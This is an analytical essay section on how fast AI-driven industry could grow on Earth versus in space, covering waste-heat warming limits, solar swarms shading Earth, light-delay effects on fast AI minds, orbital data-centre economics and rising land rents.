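Distance also causes delays. Do the Math's *Why Not Space?* compares a three-day trip to the Moon with about eight and a half months to Mars on an economical route. In Binder's solar calculation, a delay of a few days at each step of the supply chain would matter more than manufacturing time. A compact industry might double in weeks, but one scattered among the asteroids, with parts in transit for months, couldn't, however good its machines were.

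This favours starting on the Moon. Leaving it takes about 22 times less energy than leaving Earth, according to *Space Is an Untapped Resource*. *Space Prospecting* argues that everything an Earth-like industry needs is easier to mine there than on asteroids. This may be too optimistic. The Moon has very little carbon, for example, which Binder's fast-growing solar film needs because it is mostly plastic. Most of the lunar surface is also dark for two weeks at a time. Engineers could use other materials and put the panels in orbit, but each change would take time to develop, and nobody has yet measured a doubling time for any industry off Earth.

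### How long Earth would be full

The two growth rates can be put together in a simple formula. Suppose off-world industry starts at a share s of the size of industry on Earth and doubles every d_S years. Industry on Earth doubles every d_E years and has room for n doublings, so Earth is full after n × d_E years. Off-world industry needs log₂(1/s) doublings to reach the size that Earth's industry had at the start, and another n to match a full Earth. The time between the two dates is:

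gap = d_S × (log₂(1/s) + n) − n × d_E

The table uses n = 10, and all the inputs are illustrative.

| Off-world share at the start | Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time off Earth | Gap after Earth is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1 year | 6 months | None |
| One thousandth | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| One thousandth | 1 year | 2 years | 30 years |
| One millionth | 1 year | 1.5 years | 35 years |
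| One millionth | 1 month | 1 month | 20 months |

The doubling time off Earth matters most. Starting with a thousand times more industry in space shortens the wait by only about ten doublings, while halving the doubling time halves the whole wait. If off-world industry could double every six months and industry on Earth every year, as in the first row, off-world industry would catch up just as Earth filled. In the last row, very fast growth makes the gap short in calendar time, but it would also fill Earth in ten months, giving landowners and governments almost no time to react.

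The starting share today is zero, because satellites can't build more satellites. The first square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury would produce about three gigawatts, or one six-thousandth of the energy people use now. If that counted as the starting share and both industries doubled every year, industry in space would be between 12 and 13 years behind industry on Earth. Each year spent getting the first factory to work would add a year to that gap.

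Some relief could come before the gap closed. An off-world industry half the size of a full Earth's, still doubling every year, could take half the growth that no longer fit on the planet. Earth could also ship industry out, which the formula leaves out. If a full Earth shipped out 1% of its industry, off-world industry would need fewer than seven more doublings to match Earth's. But if Earth's industry had doubled ten times by then, that 1% would be about ten times the world's entire industry today, and all of it would have to be launched.

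### Why investors might wait

How soon the first off-world factories appear depends partly on interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term interest rates would therefore be high if markets expected advanced AI. Hanson argues that high rates lead investors in fast-growing economies to put off projects that last for many doublings of the economy.

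If money invested on Earth doubled every year, a project that paid nothing for ten years would have to return more than 1,000 times its cost to match that growth. Binder's series shows how much even a short delay would matter. At today's interest rates of around 5%, taking two years to build a factory adds about 10% to its cost. In an economy that doubled every ten months, the same capital could have grown nearly fivefold elsewhere in that time.

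If industry doubled more slowly in space than on Earth, investors would keep their money on Earth while good sites remained. As Earth filled up, returns there would fall and slower projects would become worthwhile. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018) describes the same sequence for the whole solar system, in which fast growth drives up interest rates until resources run short, after which rates depend more on how patient investors are. This timing would be bad for people on Earth, because large amounts of money would flow into space only when their land was already under heavy pressure.

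Investors could anticipate this, however. If the first off-world factory took five years to set up, a firm that expected Earth to be full in ten years could wait five years and still be ready in time. The economy would be 32 times larger when the firm started building, so the factory would take up a much smaller share of it. Some would go earlier for other reasons. Governments might want military bases, and firms might fear that rivals would take the best sites, a motive Hanson treats in a separate model. Bezos is already spending money on the Moon with no prospect of a quick return.

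The argument also fails if industry grows faster in space than on Earth. If Armstrong and Sandberg's seven-month figure applied to a whole industry, not only its energy supply, high interest rates would draw investment to Mercury. But investors would have to believe the figure before anyone had tested it, and the five-year wait for the first collectors would put many off.

Governments that wanted to protect people's land could pay for the first factories. If they started five years before private investors would have, they could shorten the gap by up to five years. They would give up what the money could have earned on Earth in that time. At one doubling a year, it would have grown to 32 times the original sum.

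## Waste heat and lost sunlight

Growth could make Earth unlivable even if nobody lost any land. Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, so enough industry on the ground would warm the whole planet. Moving industry into space would avoid this warming. A large enough swarm of collectors around the Sun could still block Earth's sunlight, but waste heat would become dangerous much sooner.

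### How much heat Earth can shed

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If industry adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra too. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. If the atmosphere keeps trapping the same share of heat, then

new temperature = 288 × (1 + H/S)^¼

Here H is the heat from industry, S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, and 288 kelvin (15°C) is roughly today's average surface temperature. Because of the fourth power, 1% more heat raises the temperature by only about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 degrees.

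One per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1,200 terawatts. People now use about 20 terawatts, and if that doubled every year, it would reach 1,200 in about six years. After ten doublings, the extra heat would equal about 17% of absorbed sunlight, and Earth would warm by 11 to 12 degrees.

The estimate of 0.7 degrees is probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Spread over the planet, 1,200 terawatts is 2.4 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added so far at 2.7 watts per square metre, and Earth has already warmed by more than a degree. Today's waste heat is only about 0.04 watts per square metre.

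The oceans would delay the warming. If only their top 100 metres had to heat up, the surface would have reached about a third of its final warming by the tenth yearly doubling. Most of the rest would follow within several years, even if growth stopped then.

Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels from earlier research: 6, 12 and 42 degrees of warming. The table also includes the 1% case and the boiling point of water, and lists the heat needed for each, calculated from the formula above.

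| Warming | Extra heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 6 | Similar heating to today's added greenhouse gases |
| 6°C | 9% | 9 | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12°C | 18% | 10 | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals |
| 42°C | 72% | 12 | Earth starts to lose its water |
| 85°C | 180% | 13 to 14 | The oceans boil |

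Between the sixth doubling and the tenth, the problem would grow from one like present-day climate change to one that could drive people out of much of the world. At one doubling a year, governments would have four years to respond.

### Why the published dates differ

Balbi and Lingam find that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They assume that energy use grows by 1% a year from its level in 1800, that nearly all of it becomes heat, and that the planet's reflectivity stays the same. Their model treats the planet as a single point with one temperature. They checked it against a climate simulation of the heat that the United States and western Europe might give off in 2100. Their model gave 0.36 to 1.8 degrees of warming, and the simulation gave about half a degree.

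At 1% annual growth, energy use doubles every 70 years, or about 14 times in 1,000 years. Nearly five of those doublings have happened since 1800. The remaining nine or so would take more than 600 years at 1% growth, but nine years if energy use doubled every year.

The economist Naudé (2026) reaches a much earlier date in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* by supposing that a superintelligence raises world economic growth to 35% a year. In this scenario, energy use starts at 18 terawatts and grows nine-tenths as fast as the economy, and the oceans boil after about 30 years. (The paper's abstract says 26 years, which is roughly the result if energy use also grows by 35% a year.) The nine-tenths comes from a correlation of 0.9 between energy use and output, but a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much one grows when the other does. Boiling oceans are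 also a very late threshold, since on the same assumptions Earth would pass 6 degrees of warming after about 20 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use the same end point but let energy demand grow by 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use. They get 67 years. Smith works for Blue Origin, which has a commercial interest in moving industry to space, but their arithmetic is easy to check. They also estimate that fusion of the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen, could supply 1,200 terawatts for about 400 million years. If engineers learn to use it, waste heat will limit energy use on Earth long before the fuel supply does.

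All these dates depend on energy use continuing to grow exponentially. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) considers ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years. Energy use passes the level that astronomers associate with a civilization using all the energy available on its planet in only one of them. These are imagined futures, not forecasts, but they illustrate how an economy could change a great deal without using ever more power.

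### Solar power and sunshades

The heat estimates apply best to nuclear power, because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect energy that Earth already receives. But Balbi and Lingam show that solar power can add some heat, because dark panels absorb light that the planet would otherwise have reflected. A perfectly efficient panel that reflected nothing would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplied.

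Real panels do worse. Suppose a panel reflects no light, turns a fifth of it into electricity, and covers ground that used to reflect 30% of it. The panel adds 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, about half as much as a typical nuclear plant. A panel floating on dark ocean would add very little. But solar power only postpones the problem. If industry absorbed all the sunlight that strikes Earth, the planet would warm by about 27 degrees.

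Beaming power from an orbiting solar plant to a data centre on the ground would heat Earth more than using local sunlight efficiently, because the beamed energy would otherwise have missed the planet. Keeping that heat off Earth would require putting the computers in space too.

Balbi and Lingam mention another option, cooling Earth with sunshades in space. To offset the heat of ten doublings, the shades would have to block about 17% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. After another two and a half doublings they would have to block all of it, and crops and forests would suffer well before then.

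### Who would make industry leave

In an interview, the researcher Carl Shulman says he expects heat to be the main limit on energy use on Earth (Wiblin and Harris 2024, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*). Nuclear plants could supply an enormous amount of power, he says, but too many of them would eventually boil the oceans. Computers don't need to be near people, so a rich society could put them in orbit and protect nature on the ground.

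In the interview, Shulman describes moving industry as an option. The introduction goes further and says that heat "eventually creates pressure to move economic activity off-planet." Heat would create that pressure only if someone enforced a limit, because a firm would keep all the profit from its energy use but share the harm with everyone else. Even a firm that used a terawatt, a twentieth of all the energy people use today, would warm Earth by about 0.0006 degrees.

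When good land runs short, rents rise and firms look elsewhere. But nobody owns the planet's capacity to shed heat, so nobody charges firms for using it up. Chips also run at temperatures that would kill a person, so hotter air would raise cooling bills long before it stopped AI industry. Even an AI firm that owned all the industry on Earth might find 12 degrees of warming an acceptable expense.

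Governments could put a price on waste heat by capping the total and selling permits. A firm would then move to space once its permits cost more than it gained by staying on Earth. If the money went to ordinary people, they would earn rent on the planet's cooling capacity, as landowners do on fertile land.

Such a cap would face the same rivalry between countries as a preserve would. Shulman is reasonably hopeful that countries wouldn't grow as fast as possible, but he doubts they would restrict growth severely. The cap would be especially tempting to break, because a country that cheated would get all the extra growth while its heat spread around the world.

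Zhu and Zhu point out that rocket launches also warm the planet, so a data centre has to run in orbit long enough to make up for the warming caused by its own launch.

### Leaving room for Earth's light

Solar collectors that power industry in space can threaten life on Earth by shading the planet, even if no one attacks it. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) describes this as competition for energy, in which a Dyson swarm leaves less for life on Earth and makes that life much less likely to survive.

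The builders could spare Earth's light by giving up a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. Earth intercepts R²/4D² of that output, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, where R is Earth's radius and D is its distance from the Sun. Because Earth moves, the gap left for its light would have to travel around the Sun with it. Collectors would have to steer away or turn edge-on whenever they were about to block that light.

If the collectors didn't track Earth, they would have to leave its whole yearly path clear. That path is a thin ring around the sphere, as wide as Earth, and covers R/D of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This is some 94,000 times the area of the moving gap, but still a tiny share of the sphere. A full swarm that could double its capacity every year would make up the loss in about half an hour, compared with a fiftieth of a second for the moving gap.

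Fixed orbits alone couldn't keep the ring clear. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit would cross the plane of Earth's orbit, and with it the ring, twice each time it went around. It would have to turn edge-on at each crossing, or use the pressure of sunlight to hover outside the ring.

Both fractions are also based on a point-like Sun, but the Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth. An opening at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to leave the Sun's whole disc visible from Earth. A moving gap of that size would take up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a fixed ring about 0.7%, or roughly four days of growth. Most of the light that came through would miss Earth, though, and collectors farther out could catch it.

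Someone would have to maintain the gap for as long as the swarm existed, since broken collectors could drift into it. The movement of the other collectors would make this harder. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) notes that as a swarm grows, its members need increasingly complex manoeuvres to avoid shading one another.

### When the light would go

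For collectors in random orbits, the same paper gives the share of sunlight that they block as

share blocked = 1 − e^(−A/B)

where A is their total area and B is the area of a sphere at their distance from the Sun. While the swarm is small, each 1% of coverage blocks about 1% of the light. When the collectors' total area equals that of the sphere, they block 63%, because many of them are in one another's shadow. If they kept out of one another's way, the same area could block everything.

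In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury, the swarm grows for 31 years and its area doubles about every seven months. At that steady rate, it would cover 1% of the sphere around the Sun less than four years before completion, 10% less than two years before, and half only seven months before. People on Earth would notice almost no change in the light for about 27 years. By then, with 1% of the sphere covered, the swarm would already collect about 22 million times as much sunlight as strikes Earth. If people waited for the sunlight to dim before asking for a gap in the swarm, they would be negotiating with a far more powerful party.

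Solar collectors close to Earth could block too much sunlight much earlier. If panels turned a fifth of sunlight into electricity, matching ten doublings of today's energy use would take about 75 million square kilometres of them, more than half the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. In random low orbits, they would block about a quarter of Earth's sunlight. Builders could avoid most of this shading by using higher orbits or putting the panels farther away.

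### Dark but not necessarily cold

A completed swarm with no gap would end photosynthesis on Earth, but the planet wouldn't necessarily freeze, because the swarm would give off waste heat. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, two-thirds of the captured sunlight would leave the collectors as heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about 900 watts of infrared for each square metre of its disc, compared with the 950 or so watts of sunlight it absorbs now. Earth could still freeze if the collectors directed their heat elsewhere.

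This means that sparing Earth would take more than leaving a tiny gap in the swarm. Earth would receive the swarm's infrared as well as its usual sunlight, so the heat it absorbed would nearly double and, by the earlier formula, it would warm by about 50 degrees. The builders would also have to aim the swarm's heat away from Earth, or put up a screen with an opening for sunlight. They would need to do this before the swarm was finished, because even at a tenth of full coverage its infrared would warm Earth by more than 6 degrees.

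## Light delay, dense cities and data centres in orbit

A swarm of computers around the Sun would be several light-minutes from Earth. A person who sent it a question would wait minutes for the answer, but to an AI that thought a thousand times faster, the wait would feel like days. AIs that needed to talk to each other constantly would therefore have reason to run close together. Since the first large groups of them will be on Earth, they might stay there even when energy is much cheaper elsewhere.

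### How far away space would feel

Latency, the delay before a signal arrives, cannot be shorter than the distance divided by the speed of light. A question and its answer cover the distance twice. To a mind running k times as fast as a human one, the wait would feel like

felt delay = k × 2 × distance ÷ speed of light

The table gives the shortest possible waits. In the cable between New York and London, light travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

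| Where the other party is | Actual wait for a reply | As felt at 1,000 times human speed | As felt at 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km away | 0.0001 seconds | 0.1 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| Low orbit, 550 km overhead | 0.004 seconds | 4 seconds | 1 hour |
| London, from New York | 0.055 seconds | 55 seconds | 15 hours |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mercury | 9 to 25 minutes | 6 to 17 days | 16 to 47 years |
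| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 to 31 days | 12 to 85 years |

For an AI running at a thousand times human speed, a subjective year passes in under nine hours. Conversations with low orbit would have noticeable delays, and messages to Mars would seem to take about as long as letters to a foreign capital did in the days of mail coaches. Moving hardware would seem much slower, with the three-day trip to the Moon lasting eight subjective years and the fuel-efficient route to Mars about 700. Even AIs that planned to travel to Mars by radio would have to wait that long for the first computers to arrive.

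### Why fast minds would build cities

Hanson expects a typical working em to run about a thousand times faster than a person. Two such ems can meet in virtual reality as if they were in one room only if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time, which means they must be within about 15 kilometres of each other. He expects em speeds to cluster at levels roughly eight times apart, so ems at the next faster level would have to be within about two kilometres.

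Most ems therefore end up in a few huge city-states. Cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume of these cities. They may bring in an ice slurry and carry out water near boiling point, in which case the hardware is about that hot too. If such a city drew one terawatt and each litre of water warmed by 100 degrees, the pipes would have to carry roughly as much water as the Rhine.

The economic reason for these cities is agglomeration, the gain in output that firms and workers get from being close together. In a large city, firms can share suppliers and find specialists more easily, and ideas spread faster. A human city with twice the population of another typically has about 10% more output and 21% more patents per person. Part of this difference is because big cities attract people who would be productive anywhere. Economists who follow the same workers as they move between cities usually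 find smaller gains, of around 2 to 5% per doubling of population.

Congestion costs per person are also about a third higher in a human city of twice the size. Most ems would not need to commute, because they could meet by cable without moving their hardware. Hanson's cities can keep growing because they gain from size while avoiding one of its main drawbacks.

Measured productivity gains are 2 to 5% for each doubling of city size, so a city a thousand times larger than another would be 22 to 63% more productive. That is enough to matter, but too little to keep an industry on Earth regardless of cost. It is also unclear how much of the gain applies to AIs, because people in big cities learn a lot from those around them, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI to any site with a suitable computer. Sharing suppliers and getting spare parts quickly would still be valuable.

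A big enough cluster in orbit or on the Moon would bring the same gains, because Earth's advantage is mainly that its cluster came first.

### Turning inward

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the speed of thought, takes this reasoning further. For most of history, news travelled so slowly that distant groups drifted apart in language and culture, until the telegraph and the internet began to pull them back together. If minds ran a million times faster than ours, distant groups would drift apart again. These minds would experience a year about every 30 seconds. To them, light would seem to move at about the speed of a jet airliner, and a message to another continent would seem to take most of a day. Cannell expects civilizations to put their resources into denser and faster machines instead of distant colonies, because each increase in speed makes the wait for a spacecraft seem longer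 and less worthwhile.

This argument resembles the earlier one that high interest rates would make investors put off projects in space, but it is weaker because it depends on how long a wait feels. Some of Cannell's readers replied that a mind's patience should depend on how far ahead it plans and how long it expects to exist. A fast AI that expected to run for a billion subjective years could accept waiting 700 of them for a ship. It could also pause itself for the journey. Even if most fast minds lost interest in space, the few that didn't would collect the energy and materials there.

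The engineer Keith Henson, a former campaigner for space settlements, makes a similar case in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. His main calculation is right. If people can tolerate a two-second pause in conversation, minds a million times faster than ours have to stay within 300 metres of one another. Some of his other delays are wrong. He puts a reply from the far side of Earth's orbit at 2,169 subjective years for such minds, when it would take about 63.

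Henson imagines a sphere 300 metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling. A single layer of computers, each about the size of a coffee cup, would hold 28 million minds. At 20 kilowatts per mind, the sphere would use about 560 gigawatts. Limiting the water's warming to five degrees would take a flow of about 28,000 tonnes a second, more than the Mississippi carries.

By these figures, about 2,100 spheres would cover only 150 square kilometres of seabed but use 1,200 terawatts. If nuclear plants supplied that power, they would release heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If solar panels supplied it from sites as good as Bardi's best, they would cover a fifth of Earth's land. Minds that turned inward instead of expanding into space could still put great pressure on Earth, because crowding computers together does not reduce the power they need.

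### Work that can wait

These arguments apply only to minds that run very fast and talk constantly. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed over a wide range, so a firm could run a thousand ems at human speed for the price of one at a thousand times human speed. For work that divides easily, the slower team might do just as well. Its members would wait less than three seconds for a signal to travel to the Moon and back.

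Many tasks also need few messages. Suppose an AI running a thousand times faster than a person spends a subjective year designing a machine, and asks for advice once. Waiting for the reply adds 43 subjective minutes if the adviser is on the Moon, and a month at most if the adviser is on Mars. The computer can run something else during the wait.

Low orbit is close enough for almost any use. A satellite 550 kilometres overhead can reply in about a fifteenth of the time taken by a computer across the Atlantic. Near the horizon, the satellite is about 2,700 kilometres away and its reply takes 0.018 seconds, still much less than a reply by transatlantic cable. Replies take longer when the Earth blocks the satellite and others have to relay the signal. If delay were all that mattered, an AI firm willing to build on another continent should be willing to build in orbit.

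### What has flown so far

Several firms now hope to put data centres in orbit. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. According to The Next Web, this gave the satellite 100 times more computing power than anything previously operated in space. In December it ran Gemma, a language model from Google. Starcloud planned a 200-kilowatt successor for October 2026. Google plans to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027 as part of its own orbital AI effort, Project Suncatcher. Google has also ordered a flight on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, as Jewett (2026) reported in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*.

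In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the Sun's full power. The FCC approved part of the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. A week later Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space, according to Jewett's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (2026).

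The licence obliges SpaceX to launch just one satellite by November 2033 and requires no bond, as Canales (2026) points out in *Starmind*, so it doesn't mean that anyone will build a million. He expects a pilot fleet at most, but he used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence. SpaceX hopes to start launching the satellites as early as 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

SpaceX has also told investors that its orbital computers "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies must list such risks before they sell shares, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning may be overcautious. But SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had a motive to be too optimistic when he called the idea "a no-brainer" in January and said that space would be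 the cheapest place for AI within two to three years.

### What a launch has to cost

The best-known target for launch prices is $200 a kilogram. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, explain Google's reasoning. They spread the cost of launching a satellite over the power it supplies during its life:

launch cost per kilowatt per year = mass × launch price ÷ (power × years in service)

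One of SpaceX's recent Starlink internet satellites weighs 575 kilograms and produces an estimated 28 kilowatts for five years. At a reported current price of $3,600 a kilogram, launching it costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 a kilogram, this falls to about $810. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 for a kilowatt of electricity over a year, so orbit starts to look competitive at the $200 launch price.

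The comparison understates the cost of orbit, because $810 covers only the launch. The satellite's owner also has to pay for the solar panels, while an electricity bill on the ground already includes the cost of building the power station. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say they haven't attempted a full economic analysis.

They think the price could reach $200 a kilogram by about 2035. They find that SpaceX's price per kilogram has so far fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. When the company introduced its Falcon Heavy rocket, the price was $1,800 a kilogram and the total was 400 tonnes. From there, the total would have to double nearly ten times for the price to reach $200. That means launching about 370,000 more tonnes, or roughly 180 flights a year for ten years by Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket.

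Customers haven't seen much of this decline yet. According to Fortune, SpaceX says it has launched over 80% of all the mass sent to orbit since 2023, about 7,400 tonnes. This is about four doublings beyond 400 tonnes, which would have brought the price down to about $740 if the pattern had held. The gap between $740 and $3,600 may be mostly profit, since some estimates put SpaceX's margins as high as 75%. If so, SpaceX could launch its own computers long before its rivals could afford to buy the same service.

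Starship had reached orbit only twice by the end of November 2026. SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computers a year, which it says will take thousands of flights. Canales counts about 145 flights a year that regulators have approved or cleared. At 200 tonnes a flight and 100 kilowatts a tonne, the figure Musk uses, those flights could lift 2.9 gigawatts a year. At the power per tonne of SpaceX's next Starlink satellites, which carry no AI computers, they could lift only half as much.

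### Whether orbit is cheaper than the ground

In an independent comparison, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. By Musk's ratio, a data centre in orbit with the same computing power would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $2 billion at $200 a kilogram, which is small beside the cost of the computers. At today's price of $3,600 a kilogram, the launch would cost $36 billion, about the low estimate for building the whole data centre on the ground.

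Free sunlight saves relatively little because chips and buildings cost far more than energy. Energy for the data centre on the ground costs about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over the five years that a satellite lasts. A firm would therefore gain more from a site that made its computers 20% more productive than from one with free electricity. Orbit could also save money on power equipment, cooling systems and construction, if satellites turned out cheaper than buildings. In the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as on the ground.

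This could change as the AI population grows. If factories can produce chips much faster than anyone can find power and good sites for them, hardware will become cheap and energy will make up a larger share of costs. A site with constant sunlight would then be worth much more to AI firms than it is now.

### Cooling without air or water

Hardware in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it, as Bardi noted. At 370 kelvin, or 97°C, each square metre of surface radiates about 1,060 watts. A 100-kilowatt satellite would therefore need a radiator of about 47 square metres that radiates from both sides. This is smaller than its solar panels, which would cover about 250 square metres. Van Berkel thinks such a satellite could probably shed its heat without pumps.

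His calculation leaves out the heat the radiator absorbs from its surroundings and the difficulty of moving heat to it from the chips. A radiator at 27°C would need 2.3 times the area, but it would still be less than half the size of the solar panels. Cooling adds weight and may need clever engineering, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't rule out individual satellites of this size.

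A dense city would be much harder to build in orbit than on the ground. The cities Hanson describes bring in cold water and power from outside, whereas a cluster of satellites has to collect its own sunlight and needs a clear view of space to radiate its heat. Because of light delay, minds running a thousand times faster than ours could comfortably share a city only about 15 kilometres across. An unbroken sheet of solar panels that wide would supply about 70 gigawatts. A city on the ground could draw many times that from distant power stations.

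### Why training is harder to move than answering

AI chips already have something like agglomeration. To train a large model, thousands of racks of chips each work on part of the data, then combine their results before the next step. This requires exchanging enormous amounts of data, so builders put the racks in the same building and connect them with dense cabling. Answering users' questions takes much less communication between racks. Van Berkel thinks a single satellite could soon do it alone, and he finds the prospects for that kind of work in orbit promising.

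For training, he compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites arranged in a cube. When one half of the machines sends data to the other half, the ground network can carry 28,800 terabytes per second and the satellite network 10, assuming laser links like those on current Starlink satellites. By his figures, training a trillion-parameter model at full speed would need about 4,000 terabytes per second, so the satellites would train it at least 400 times more slowly. His calculation is crude, and he concludes only roughly that training would cost 100 or more times as much in orbit.

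Google's designers want to reduce the gap by flying satellites close together. A laser beam spreads out, so halving the distance between two satellites quadruples the light that reaches the receiver. Their example has 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central point, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. They think each link could carry 10 terabits a second, about 100 times as much as Starlink's. Even with links that fast, van Berkel's cube would still have at most a quarter of the ground network's capacity. He thinks even ten years is an optimistic estimate for when training the largest models in orbit would become affordable.

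Radiation is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Google's team put one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam and found that its memory began to malfunction only at almost three times the dose they expect over five years behind shielding. They estimate that in orbit, radiation would corrupt about one answer in three million without being detected. That error rate is probably acceptable for answering questions, but they say the effect on training needs more study. Broken chips would also be hard to replace, so operators would have to launch spares.

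The first AI work to leave Earth would therefore probably be work that needs little communication between machines. Work that needs the most communication would stay on the ground, as Hanson's reasoning suggests, and would keep competing for power and for sites near good networks.

### Which of Earth's resources orbit would spare

Companies want to put data centres in orbit partly because power and permits are hard to get on the ground. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) cites surging demand for AI computing, abundant solar energy and radiative cooling. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes the plan as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on land, where local opposition has also grown. Moravec similarly expected taxes and safety rules to push robot companies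 into space. Local opposition may start to move AI industry off Earth long before the planet runs short of land.

However, orbital data centres relieve demand for only some of Earth's resources. They need no farmland for their panels and no river water for cooling, but their chips, metal and fuel all come from Earth. Unlike self-sustaining industry, they also can't build more of themselves, so their number can grow only as fast as factories and launch sites on the ground allow. If SpaceX reached and held a rate of 100 gigawatts of capacity launched each year, and each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 500 gigawatts, less than 3% of the energy people use now.

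Cheap computing in orbit could increase the pressure on Earth's factories and mines. If it lowered the cost of running AI workers, firms would run more of them and order more chips. Orbital data centres would also pollute the atmosphere, because most dead satellites in low orbit eventually burn up there and leave particles of aluminium oxide. Researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration simulated 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year and found that the particles changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by about 1.5 degrees. Musk's goal would involve launching a million tonnes a year. The FCC did no environmental review before it granted the licence, and it put off deciding on SpaceX's request to leave some dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun.

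By Ricardo's reasoning, the cost of computing in orbit also limits what AI firms will pay for land. Suppose that a gigawatt of computing costs $35 billion on the ground and 50% more in orbit, the smallest gap in the models that Canales reviewed. A firm then saves $17.5 billion by staying on Earth. Solar panels to power the data centre would cover about 25 square kilometres on sites as good as Bardi's best. If the firm had no cheaper alternative on the ground, it could pay up to $700 million per square kilometre, or about $2.8 million an acre, before orbit became cheaper. That is hundreds of times the average price of American farmland, so at today's estimated costs, the option of moving to orbit would do very little to hold down what firms offer landowners.

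## Rising land prices and the choice to sell

People could lose most of Earth's land through voluntary sales. An AI firm that wants a site with plenty of sun, water or a good grid connection may be able to offer far more for it than any farmer or householder. Many owners would accept and become rich. People without land would get nothing from these sales and would pay more for food, housing and electricity as firms turned farms and neighbourhoods into power plants. Expansion into space could limit this by giving AI firms somewhere else to build.

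### The most a site can charge

By Ricardo's reasoning, once AI firms have run out of free land on Earth, the most they will pay for a site is

highest yearly rent = yearly output × (cost per unit off Earth − cost per unit on the site before rent)

A hectare of solar panels on a site as sunny as Bardi's best would average 400 kilowatts and produce about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. If each kilowatt-hour cost 10 cents in orbit and 3 cents on the ground before rent (both prices are invented), a firm would save 7 cents per kilowatt-hour by staying on Earth. It could therefore pay up to about $245,000 a year in rent for the hectare. American cropland rented for an average of $160 an acre in 2026, or about $395 a hectare, according to Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026). The table shows how the maximum rent falls as orbital power gets cheaper.

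| Cost of orbital power per kilowatt-hour | Highest yearly rent per hectare | Multiple of average US cropland rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $245,000 | 620 |
| 5 cents | $70,000 | 180 |
| 3.5 cents | $17,500 | 44 |
| 3.1 cents | $3,500 | 9 |
| 3.01 cents | $350 | 0.9 |
| 3 cents or less | Nothing | 0 |

If the cost of orbital power fell from 10 cents to 3.5 cents, the rent an owner could charge would fall by 93%. That wouldn't keep the field in crops, because a solar firm could still pay 44 times as much as a farmer does now. Farmers could compete at today's farm rents only if orbital power cost at most about a hundredth of a cent more than power on the ground.

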